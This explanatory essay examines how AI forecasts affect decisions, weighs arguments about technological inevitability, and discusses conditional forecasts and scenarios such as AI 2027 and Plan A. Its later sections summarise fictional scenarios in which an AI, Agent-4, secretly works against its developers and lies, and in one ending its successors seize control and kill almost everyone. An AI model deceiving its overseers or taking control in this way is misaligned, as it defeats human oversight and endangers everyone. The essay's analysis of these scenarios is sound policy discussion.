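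A forecaster could still appear accurate on average. Suppose the same situation came up many times and the forecaster alternated between 50% and 51%. The laboratories would race half the time, almost exactly matching the average forecast, even though every forecast was wrong by at least 30 points. Dai mentioned computer science research on this weakness, in which a forecaster who wants only to be right on average adjusts later forecasts to cancel earlier mistakes.

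Jumps are more likely when few people decide, because a single committee vote can change the outcome. When many decision-makers react at different levels, their combined response usually changes gradually. The forecaster's ignorance can also smooth out a jump. If the government's trigger is secret and equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 60%, an announcement of 50% has an even chance of setting it off. The chance of racing is then the average of 80% and 20%, which is 50%, so the announcement is accurate given what the forecaster knows. A government that wants usable forecasts should therefore avoid tying drastic action to one published threshold, and could tighten its controls gradually instead.

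Other reactions allow several accurate announcements. In a stag hunt, laboratories that expect a race join it and laboratories that expect restraint hold back. Suppose the chance of racing is

- 20% if x is at most 40%;
- 3x − 1 if x is between 40% and 65%;
- 95% if x is at least 65%.

This reaction is continuous, and forecasts of 20%, 50% and 95% would each be accurate if announced. The 50% forecast is unstable, however. If the forecaster announces 52% instead, the result is 56%. Announcing 56% next time leads to 68%, and announcing 68% leads to 95%. Starting from 48%, the same process ends at 20%.

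A forecaster who knows all this can't use accuracy to choose between 20% and 95%, since either forecast will prove right. Yet the choice helps determine whether the laboratories race. Here Véliz's claim that predictions produce futures is strictly correct, even for an honest forecaster, and somebody has to answer Huang's question about what the forecasters want to happen.

Scoring forecasters on accuracy can make matters worse. A common penalty is the squared error, which for an announced probability x of a race is (1 − x)² if the laboratories race and x² if they don't. The average penalty is 0.16 for announcing 20% and 0.0475 for announcing 95%, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about this score will announce 95% and help to start the race.

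### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in systems that routinely make predictions about people. When a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default, it charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called this performative prediction and studied what happens when a company keeps retraining its model on data that the previous version helped to create.

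"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two goals. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error once people have reacted. In the example with f(x) = 0.9 − 0.6x and squared error, the stable forecast is the accurate one, 56.25%. The optimal forecast is about 54.5%, although it results in a 57.3% chance of racing. Its error is lower because it moves the chance of racing slightly further from 50%, which makes the outcome slightly easier to predict. The difference is tiny here (0.2455 against 0.2461), but it shows that the forecast with the lowest error after people react may not be an honest one.

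Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that this conflict is general. Scoring rules that reward honesty when a forecast has no influence usually stop doing so when it has some. For yes-or-no questions, they found rules under which the forecast with the highest expected score is as close as one likes to an accurate one, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They proved that no such rules exist for questions with more than two possible outcomes, such as "race, pause or merge".

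Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also found conditions under which repeated retraining converges without anyone knowing f in advance. For a single probability and squared error, it converges if a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. With f(x) = 0.9 − 0.6x, a forecaster who starts at 90% and always announces the last result moves to 36%, 68%, 49% and 61%, and is within one point of the accurate forecast, 56.25%, after seven revisions. With a stronger reaction, such as f(x) = 1.1 − 1.2x, the accurate forecast is 50%, but a forecaster who starts at 60% moves to 38%, 64%, 33% and then 71%, missing by more each time.

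A bank can observe thousands of loans between one version of its model and the next. A forecaster of an AI race sees only one outcome, either a race or a pause, which would not show whether the right forecast to announce was 56% or 90%. The procedure may still work for quantities that people measure repeatedly, such as quarterly spending on data centres.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) comes closer to Véliz's concern. It measures how far a company can change people's behaviour through its choice of algorithm. A company with little of this power can do no better than predict from current data, but one with a lot may gain more by steering people towards whatever is profitable. In the paper's model, competition and alternatives reduce this power. By analogy, one famous scenario is more dangerous than twenty competing ones. In *About Us*, the AI Futures Project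 encouraged readers to challenge its scenario and offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative, but Kokotajlo told Sun that a contest had drawn only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

### Evidence that AI forecasts change decisions

There is good evidence that influential people have come across *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and team members gave a talk at OpenAI. The group has also run more than 30 sessions of an exercise that starts from the scenario. Participants included congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the group says many of them found the exercise helpful for thinking about how advanced AI might develop. It is unclear from this evidence whether the scenario changed anyone's decisions.

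Vice-President Vance's 2025 interview is the best-known case. Asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. His answer could mean that the scenario failed, since he had read it and still thought mainly about the race with China. It could also mean that the scenario had a remarkable effect, since a vice-president now treated a pause as conceivable. Nobody knows what he would have said without reading it, so the interview is weak evidence for either reading.

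The evidence of harm is no better. Kokotajlo feared that companies would use the scenario to raise money but did not name one that had. Huang described only one discouraged friend and did not report that the friend had stopped working on AI safety.

Research on other forecasts makes some influence plausible. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested the kind of effect that Dai mentioned. In its experiments, people who saw a candidate's probability of winning became more certain of the result, and in a game that imitated an election they were less willing to pay the cost of voting when the odds were lopsided. Chip makers spent decades publishing joint roadmaps based on the expected pace of Moore's Law, so that suppliers knew when to have the next generation of equipment ready. People meant to fulfil these forecasts, though the technology might have kept a similar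 pace without them.

Voters and equipment makers are far more numerous than the heads of AI companies, and researchers can study them repeatedly. To learn how AI forecasts affect decisions, researchers could show different forecasts to randomly chosen officials or engineers and compare what they then recommend. The experiment would at least show whether a forecast of racing makes its readers more or less willing to pause. A forecaster who wants to correct for readers' reactions needs to know this to decide whether to announce a higher or lower number.

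## How much choice can change the course of a technology

A forecast that makes officials more willing to pause AI development matters only if a pause would change something. Some people doubt that it would, because they think companies and governments under similar pressures end up building the same things. On their view, a modeller loses little by leaving choice out. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that human choices hardly alter how technology develops.

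### The Mechanize argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend an unusually strong version. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs, and they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

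1. Each technology needs earlier ones, so inventions can come only in certain orders. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do so independently.
3. Societies that had no contact with each other developed similar technologies, which suggests that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
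4. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages that nothing else can supply, efforts to do without it fail.
5. AI that does whole jobs would offer such advantages, so people will build it whatever anyone decides now.

The conclusion covers several questions that a forecaster needs to keep apart:

| Question | Barnett and colleagues' answer |
| --- | --- |
| Will full automation arrive? | Yes, whatever people choose |
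| When? | People can delay it or speed it up |
| In what form? | AI that replaces workers will outcompete tools that assist them |
| Who will benefit? | Probably most people, because the gains will far exceed the costs |

Barnett and colleagues concede that choices affect timing, which matters most for a model that forecasts dates. They accept that barriers can slow technological development, and they end by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". In the example of a milestone at 1,000 times today's effective compute, the wait is 2.5, 3, 4.3 or 7.6 years, depending on what companies do and how algorithmic progress responds. All four dates are compatible with inevitability, so Barnett and colleagues have to reject only the case in which everyone stops work and the milestone never comes.

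A technology can be certain to arrive and still be a long way off. Suppose governments ban it, and each year there is a 5% chance that the ban breaks down. The ban will break down eventually, but it lasts 20 years on average, and the chance that it lasts longer than that is 0.95^20, or 36%. The 5% matters for predicting when the technology will arrive, but not for predicting whether it ever will.

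### Replaceable inventors

The evidence for step 2 is a list of coincidences. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones, with Bell's the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. Kelly (2010) had already argued from coincidences like these that if history started again, inventions would appear in a very similar order.

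Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that a technology seldom depends on one inventor. Imagine 20 teams working independently on a problem, each succeeding at an average rate of once in 20 years. The first success will take a year on average. If one team quits on principle, the average wait rises from 12 months to about 12.6. An engineer who refuses to work on AI may well delay it by even less.

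But if funding cuts halve every team's rate of success, the average wait doubles to two years. The story of Hall and Héroult shows that either man could have replaced the other, but not what would have happened if investors in both countries had lost interest in aluminium.

Barnett and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a system like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The gap was short, but people still had to decide to buy the chips and use them to train such a system. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago lists other decisions that sped AI up before it was obviously profitable. Google published the design behind modern language models, donors who expected no return funded OpenAI, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed.

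Drago believes such choices brought human-level AI decades closer. He gives little evidence for an effect that large, and the history of simultaneous invention suggests that another company would have done the same sooner than that. But even a three-year delay would double the wait in the 1,000-fold example.

### Societies that never met

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had lived apart for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both societies had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, monarchs, tax officials and standing armies. They compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but have much the same parts.

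Drago responds with the example of the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, although the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than 60 miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago doubts this because people could have pushed wheelbarrows. He also mentions an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the heavens, which nobody matched for well over a thousand years, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for almost two thousand years.

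Barnett and colleagues could reply that Mexico did eventually adopt the wheel. Drago anticipates this and objects that adopting a technology from another society is different from inventing it independently. Barnett and colleagues would also give up any claim about timing with this reply, because if "the same technologies in the same order" allows a delay of a thousand years, it is compatible with every published AI forecast.

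Ilija Lichkovski, another critic of Mechanize, adds that the list of similarities omits the difference that mattered most in 1519, that the Spanish had ocean-going ships and a greater capacity for organised violence. He also points out that Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed little because casting thousands of characters was so laborious, whereas European printers needed only a small set of letters. A colleague of his draws the opposite lesson from this case, because computers now print Chinese as easily as English and the two traditions have converged. Both are right, because printers converged on the most efficient method over a thousand years, but the result over a century depended on local conditions. Forecasts of AI development mostly cover five to thirty years, which is closer to the shorter period.

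### Technologies that people held back

If incentives always win, nobody should be able to point to a useful technology that people chose not to develop. Barnett and colleagues discuss the two obvious candidates, nuclear power and human cloning, along with several attempts at restraint that failed:

| Technology | Attempted restraint | Result | Barnett and colleagues' explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
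| Industrial machinery | Britain banned exports in the early 19th century | Smugglers took the designs abroad | Large gains for whoever got them |
| Strong encryption | The United States classed it as a munition in the 1990s | Controls collapsed within five years | Software spread over the internet |
| Nuclear weapons | International efforts to limit their spread | Many countries built them | Nothing else is nearly as powerful |
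| Nuclear power | Heavy regulation | Nearly ended in the United States | Coal, oil and gas do the same job |
| Human cloning | Restraint worldwide | Has held for about a generation | Any advantage would take decades to appear |

The explanation for nuclear power is plausible, and one of Lichkovski's examples happens to support it. He notes that the US Navy kept running hundreds of reactors without an accident while the public turned against civilian ones. A submarine that has to stay underwater for months has no good substitute for a reactor, whereas a city can burn gas. But Germany was still demolishing nuclear plants in the 2020s, even though this reduced its energy supply, so having a substitute made it possible to abandon nuclear power but did not make it inevitable.

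Cloning is harder for determinists to explain. One critic of the essay points out that copies of the greatest mathematicians could give a country an immense advantage. The likely explanation is that a clone takes more than 20 years to grow up. An investor who wants a 10% annual return values a gain 25 years away at about 9% of its eventual size. AI systems can earn money within months of their training, so cloning is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears.

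Barnett and colleagues regard the halt to cloning as too recent to tell us much about whether humanity can resist a technology. But the halt has lasted about a generation, and an AI modeller who left out a restraint that long would get the date badly wrong.

Governments failed to prevent the development of nuclear weapons, but restraint affected how far the weapons spread and what people did with them. Only nine countries have them today, although many more could build them. The world's stockpile has fallen far below its Cold War peak, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

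Drago complains that no evidence could count against Mechanize's position. If people give up a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say it must not have offered a decisive advantage, and if people build it, they can say it must have. The charge is fair for cases explained after the event, but they also name two conditions that could be checked beforehand: whether the technology has a substitute and how soon it pays. A proper test would score a large sample of technologies on both conditions before looking at how long any restraint lasted. With only a handful of examples, each side can choose the ones that suit it. Another critic mentions silk, whose production methods China kept from spreading westward for at least 300 years despite the huge profits open to anyone who learned them.

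### Competition and the push to adopt

Allan Dafoe, who studied technological determinism as an academic and later joined Google DeepMind, offers an account of when restraint fails. In a 2015 article, he called the mechanism military–economic adaptationism. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he agreed with an old argument against determinism, that technology only opens a door, but added that military and economic competition "forces us through".

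A new technology can spread by selection, even though most groups may ignore it at first. If one group uses it and becomes richer or stronger, the others have to adopt it too or gradually lose resources to that group. None of them needs to want the result, and Dafoe thinks the median person's health and welfare probably declined for a long time after the invention of farming.

The pressure to adopt a technology builds faster when the technology gives a larger advantage. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and one refuses a technology and grows at 2% a year. If the other adopts it and grows at 5%, it takes about 79 years to become ten times as rich as the first. If it grows at 30%, it takes about nine and a half years. Barnett and colleagues expect any nation that rejects AI to fall far behind quickly, which is reasonable if AI brings explosive growth. If AI brings only an ordinary boost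 to productivity, a country could refuse it for decades before competition forced it to adopt.

Competition also acts most directly on a technology that already works. Before anyone has it, no country is losing ground to a rival that does, and someone has to pay for its development based on a belief about what it will be worth. Fear of a rival can motivate that spending, as in models of AI races, but those models can also have an equilibrium in which everyone holds back.

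Dafoe thinks determinists and their opponents are partly talking about different scales. From the 1980s, many historians and sociologists closely studied inventions like the bicycle and found competing ideas, dead ends and outcomes that nobody could have foreseen. These "social constructivists" concluded that technology has no course of its own. Dafoe replies that their methods could not explain patterns visible only at a larger scale, such as Moore's Law or the rise in civilisations' energy use. Someone modelling world computing power over 30 years therefore has more reason to trust a trend than someone modelling one company's next product.

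The economist Jakub Growiec takes a middle position, in which technology determines which decisions are possible but doesn't force any of them, and people create new options by inventing things. Almost everyone avoids danger individually, but he thinks humanity as a whole takes enormous risks, because nobody is in charge and someone always tries the new thing. He expects a handful of unusual people to launch a superintelligence as soon as they can. A model of his view would need equations for what is technically possible each year and a separate probability that somebody does it, which he would set close to 100%.

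Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, disputes the assumption that humanity will remain as divided as it is now. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent today, but he thinks it is becoming more capable of acting on shared intentions, and that a civilisation that could do so would be able to choose among technologies. Such coordination would directly weaken Dafoe's mechanism, because selection depends on there being rivals. Suppose ten countries could each break a ban on some technology, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 40% a year, and the ban lasts two and a half years on average. If better inspections cut each country's chance to 0.5%, the ban lasts about 20 years on average.

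Kulveit doesn't show that coordination will improve fast enough to matter for AI. He describes a race between people who build tools for cooperation and people who build technology that displaces human workers, and another participant in the same discussion saw almost no chance that the first group would win. But anyone who models several decades of AI development with a fixed level of coordination is taking a side in that dispute.

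### Individuals at decisive moments

Lichkovski's main objection is that influence is very unequally distributed, so averages hide the moments when history could have gone another way. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on. Lichkovski thinks that if Petrov had followed protocol, the result would probably have been nuclear war and the end of advanced civilisation. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Vasili Arkhipov similarly refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine.

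These cases refute the claim that technology will advance regardless of what anyone chooses. Even Lichkovski's colleague, who thinks automation is inevitable, makes an exception for a catastrophe that destroys humanity or returns it to the Stone Age. The cases give less support to Lichkovski's broader claim that many small differences add up and make the possible courses of history diverge more and more, because some disturbances fade. Dafoe gives the example of the German and Japanese economies, which returned to their pre-war paths less than a decade after the devastation of the Second World War.

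*Are technologies inevitable* describes the issue as one of path dependence. If path dependence is strong, the starting point greatly affects where people end up, and if it is weak, all roads lead to the same place. The distinction is easy to see in the 1,000-fold example. Suppose companies freeze spending in the second year only:

- If spending then returns to its old growth rate, the milestone comes after 3.4 years instead of 3, and every later milestone is about five months late too.
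- If companies make up the missing spending in the third year, the milestone arrives on time and the freeze leaves no trace.
- If the freeze persuades governments that pausing is possible and they order longer ones, the delay grows.

Barnett and colleagues' image of a stream fits the second case best, and Lichkovski's branching history fits the third. To choose between these cases, a modeller has to assume something about what people do after the freeze, because the equations for chips and algorithms do not cover it.

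Dafoe thinks large systems often resist attempts to change them, but that the ideas and character of a few people matter a great deal in a crisis. He joined DeepMind partly because he could advise its leaders better from inside the company. On this view, a forecaster could treat the long-run growth of computing as a trend and assign separate probabilities to a few moments when a small group might change it. Those moments are hard to identify beforehand. An analyst in 1982 might have estimated the risk of a false alarm, but could hardly have predicted how Petrov would interpret it.

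### The form AI takes and who gains from it

Drago thinks people can steer the order in which technologies arrive even if they cannot prevent any of them. This approach, called differential technological development, means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He says nothing in physics requires tools for cyberattack to come before tools for defence.

His best case is renewable energy. It could not compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments subsidised it and investors backed it until it could. The mechanism is a learning curve, in which a product becomes cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, a technology that starts out five times too expensive becomes competitive after a little over seven doublings. Someone has to pay for those doublings before they are profitable, and the choice of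 which technology to fund helps determine which one later looks efficient.

Drago hopes the same can happen with AI that assists workers. His start-up, Workshop Labs, builds AI for individual users, so he has a commercial interest here, as the founders of Mechanize do. Barnett and colleagues answer that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago replies that assistants have more potential customers, so their makers would learn faster, but he admits that both sides are speculating. Learning curves apply to robots too. Early support would have a lasting effect only if it gave assistants a lead that automation could not later overcome. Drago himself fears that once enough people have lost their jobs, they will no longer be able to pay for assistants.

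A choice to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them would appear in METR's equation as a slower rise in f, the share of research tasks that AI does. A modeller who fits the path of f to today's products assumes that companies will keep dividing their effort between replacement and assistance in much the same way.

Lichkovski's colleague accepts that automation is coming but thinks people can choose its consequences. On this account, production pushes societies towards better technology, but they can still decide "where, how fast, and for whose benefit" they use it. The colleague argues that most people have no say because so few own the technology. The words "how fast" imply that people can choose the timing of automation even if it is inevitable.

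Barnett's own figures imply that distribution matters a great deal. Drago quotes an article in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. Mechanize's founders expect investments, welfare and charity to support people instead, but these depend on property rights and taxes, which governments can change. A growth model can therefore correctly predict total output and the date of full automation without reliably predicting how most people will live. *Water Above the Ocean* makes the related moral argument that people who build AI should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

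### Aggressive and cautious adopters

Suppose one organisation in ten starts using a new kind of AI after a year and the other nine wait 20 years, so the average delay is 18.1 years. A model's forecast depends heavily on whether it uses the shortest, average or longest delay, even though all three describe the same decisions.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", stress how slowly most organisations adopt it. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason. For example, one tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to continue wherever mistakes have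 serious consequences.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that *AI as Normal Technology* looks only at the most cautious organisations, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals buy few sepsis predictors, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people didn't wait for their institutions to decide, so a model that counted only purchases by hospitals and courts would miss them.

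However, a technology can have many users who each use it only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could take a whole policy from a chatbot in one session. That is true of some decisions but can't be assumed of most, so neither the share of adults nor the share of working hours is a good general measure of AI's influence.

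The two sides disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's benefits and harms to come mostly from its use across society, so the average organisation matters to them. The AI Futures Project concentrates on AI companies, governments and armed forces. It expects the companies to use AI to improve AI, which they can do without the cooperation of institutions such as hospitals. If that produces superintelligence, the Project expects the superintelligence to help overcome other obstacles, including by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. The caution of ordinary institutions would then delay the economic effects less than their past behaviour suggests.

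Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project also disagree about whether one obstacle is a human decision or a technical quantity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will need experiments on people and organisations to make discoveries in medicine or economic policy, and that societies will probably not allow those experiments to expand quickly. They say self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for similar reasons. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the problem is how much AI learns from each example, which it treats as "a parameter to enter into the models". More efficient learning would reduce the number of experiments needed. But if a regulator wants to know whether a drug is still safe after five years, the test will take five years however efficiently the AI learns, and a modeller still has to assume what the regulator will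 accept.

The fastest adopter sets the pace only while nobody else can stop it. If five companies decide independently and each is likely to continue, at least one almost certainly will, so a modeller could ignore any single company's decision and lose little accuracy. But if a government has a 20% chance of stopping all five, the chance that at least one continues falls to about 80%, and almost all the remaining uncertainty is about what the government will decide.

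## Scenarios and conditional forecasts instead of a single estimate

When a date depends mostly on what one government decides, a forecaster can make a conditional forecast without guessing the decision. An example of a conditional forecast is "if companies freeze spending after year one, the milestone arrives after 4.3 years". For decisions that don't fit into an equation, forecasters can avoid guessing by using scenarios or exercises in which people play companies and governments.

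### Observed pauses and imposed pauses

The "if" in a conditional forecast can refer to an observation or an intervention, a distinction the computer scientist Judea Pearl draws in his work on causation. P(accident | pause) is the chance of an accident at a laboratory observed to pause. P(accident | do(pause)) is the chance of an accident if someone makes the laboratory pause, whatever it would have done otherwise. The two differ if laboratories pause for reasons that also affect accidents.

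Danger is an obvious reason of this kind. Suppose 100 laboratories are in a dangerous situation and 100 are in a fairly safe one. In the dangerous situation, a pause cuts the chance of a serious accident from 40% to 20%. In the safe one, it cuts the chance from 4% to 2%. Pausing therefore halves the risk for everybody. But 80 of the endangered laboratories choose to pause, compared with only 10 of the safe ones:

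| | Laboratories | Expected accidents | Accident rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to pause | 90 | 16.2 | 18% |
| Chose to carry on | 110 | 11.6 | 11% |
| If all had to pause | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| If none could pause | 200 | 44 | 22% |

Someone who compared only the laboratories' own choices would conclude that pauses cause accidents. Pearl's method avoids this by calculating the risk at each level of danger, then averaging over how common each level is, regardless of who paused:

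P(accident | do(pause)) = sum over levels of danger of P(accident | pause, danger) × P(danger)

In this example, the result is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 11%. The method works only if the observer knows how dangerous each situation was and if nothing else affects both pauses and accidents. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed security incidents, so any later trouble at the company might come from the problems that made it pause.

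The head of a laboratory who already knows that her situation is dangerous needs neither average. She should compare 20% with 40%.

Conditional prediction markets can mislead in the same way. Traders bet on whether an accident will follow a pause, and the organiser refunds the bets if nobody pauses. Traders make money by predicting what follows the pauses that actually happen, so the prices should settle near 18% for pausing and 11% for carrying on. A board that treated these prices as the effects of its decision would carry on and double its risk. Traders could instead bet on a pause decided by lottery, but few boards would agree to decide that way.

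The same ambiguity affects dates. The 4.3 years in the 1,000-fold example comes from setting spending growth to 1 and keeping the technical gain at 4-fold a year. Suppose companies usually freeze spending because algorithmic progress has been disappointing, and the technical gain after a freeze is only 3-fold a year. The milestone then arrives after 5.2 years. An investor who hears that companies have frozen spending should expect 5.2 years. A government that orders a freeze when the technology is progressing well should expect 4.3, provided the order doesn't itself slow technical progress.

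### The 60% in a combined forecast

An outsider may still want one forecast that covers every decision. Suppose there is a 60% chance that companies carry on spending, a 30% chance that they freeze spending after year one, and a 10% chance that all work stops for good. The milestone is reached after 3 years in the first case, after 4.3 in the second and never in the third. The median is 3 years, and there is a 90% chance of reaching the milestone within 4.3 years.

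The average wait is not finite, because in one case the milestone never arrives. A forecaster could average only the cases in which it does arrive, which gives 3.4 years, but that leaves out the decision to stop. The forecaster could instead assume that people eventually resume work at the old pace. The average wait is then 8.4 years if they resume after 50 years and 13.4 years if they resume after 100, so it depends mostly on how long a stop would last, which is very hard to estimate.

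An investor might find the median and the 90% useful, but a minister who could order a freeze would learn much less from them. In this example the technology is perfectly predictable and the whole range comes from what people decide, but the minister would probably mistake it for uncertainty about the technology.

The median can also misrepresent the effect of the minister's efforts. If a campaign for a freeze lowers the chance of carrying on from 60% to 51%, the median stays at 3 years, and the campaign seems to have failed. A further drop to 49% raises the median to 4.3 years.

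Real forecasts also contain technical uncertainty, which makes it more important to keep the decision separate. Suppose nobody knows whether technology will multiply effective compute by 3 or by 6 each year:

| Decision after year one | Technical gain of 3-fold a year | Technical gain of 6-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | 3.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Freeze spending | 5.5 years | 3.3 years |

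A summary of "2.6 to 5.5 years" is accurate, but it combines the effect of a freeze, which the minister can decide on, with the effect of how fast technology improves, which the minister can only wait to find out. In the table, a freeze gains about two years if technology improves slowly and less than ten months if it improves fast. A government might consider a freeze worthwhile if it gains two years but not if it gains ten months, so it would want to know how fast technology will improve before deciding.

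Forecasters can serve both readers by publishing the date for each decision and, separately, the probability of each decision, which the investor can then combine. Someone who thinks the chances are 40%, 40% and 20% can use the same dates and get a median of 4.3 years. But nobody can recover the dates for each decision from a combined forecast.

Making a separate forecast for each combination of decisions becomes impractical when there are many of them. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 combinations, which is too many forecasts for a reader to compare. Somebody has to choose a few decisions to show and assume answers for the rest, as the writer of a scenario does.

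### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project built *AI 2027* around one such decision. In the story, the American company OpenBrain relies on an AI, Agent-4, for much of its research. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

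The two endings split at a committee vote whose result two members could have changed by switching sides. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, whose successors take control and kill almost everyone by 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain then cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, brings in outside experts and catches the AI lying.

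This is close to what Pearl means by setting a choice. Both versions are the same up to the vote, including Agent-4's hidden aims, so readers don't have to wonder whether the committee slowed down because the AI was more dangerous in that version. The branch also partly addresses Huang's complaint that readers cannot see where decisions come in.

However, the writers approached the two endings differently. According to the AI Futures Project, they wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result, and added the slowdown ending to also show a more hopeful possibility. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in the scenario's notes that the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The race ending is therefore a forecast of what follows from the vote, while the slowdown ending shows that a vote to slow down could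 turn out well.

A committee member would need to know how often each choice turns out well, which the two endings don't show. They could read exactly as they do whether slowing down prevented disaster in 90% of cases and racing in 10%, or the figures were 15% and 10%. Two more endings would make this limitation clearer, one where the committee slows down and loses control anyway, and one where it races and the AI turns out to be safe.

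The story also fixes many other decisions, including two that could have had their own branches. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down when employees protest. In the race ending, China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, and the American president rejects the offer because his side is winning.

A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes two assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors only one month behind it, and the scenario no longer assumes that the company discovers that Agent-4 is disloyal and shuts it down. Under these conditions, a vote by one company's committee would decide much less.

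A detailed story is also unlikely to come true as a whole, even if each part is likely. If it contains 20 independent events with a 90% chance each, the chance that all of them happen is about 12%. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the scenario depicts roughly the timing they thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Readers can learn from the story how one decision leads to another, but it isn't a reliable timetable.

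Some branches in a scenario represent uncertain outcomes rather than decisions. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, written for policymakers, has five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", a leading company bets on a final training run with five times more computing than any public model. The run disappoints in one ending and succeeds in the other. Policymakers can't choose between these endings, but they can look for measures that help in both. Better defences against cyberattack, for example, keep rising cybercrime under control after the disappointing run and would limit the damage after the successful one, when hackers get hold of powerful AI agents.

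### Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which presents "Plan A" as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though its writers consider it plausible enough to aim for. The Hungarian site Qubit, in *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, reports that the group intends such documents as strategic scenarios, not prophecies. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the argument is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

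Plan A assumes that America makes good choices, according to *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario. Everyone else has to behave believably, and tries to thwart America when there is something to gain. Plan A is therefore a conditional forecast, which takes America's decisions as given and predicts everyone else's. The head of a laboratory who uses a model to decide what to do should likewise take her own decisions as given and predict other people's.

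The writers had to argue for China's part in the agreement, since they could not assume it. They expect China to accept because it has similar fears about AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither side trusts the other, so the agreement has to hold even if both try to cheat:

1. The two countries control the supply of new AI chips together, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them.
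2. They trace existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centres. The writers estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that inspectors from the other side can monitor.

China could still hide the remaining 1.5%. The writers calculate that a secret project with so few chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, which Alexander gives as one reason not to delay much longer than that. His other reasons are that agreements between rivals tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did, and that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. *AI 2027* predicts the date of superintelligence, whereas in Plan A the governments choose a date and the writers ask which dates are safe.

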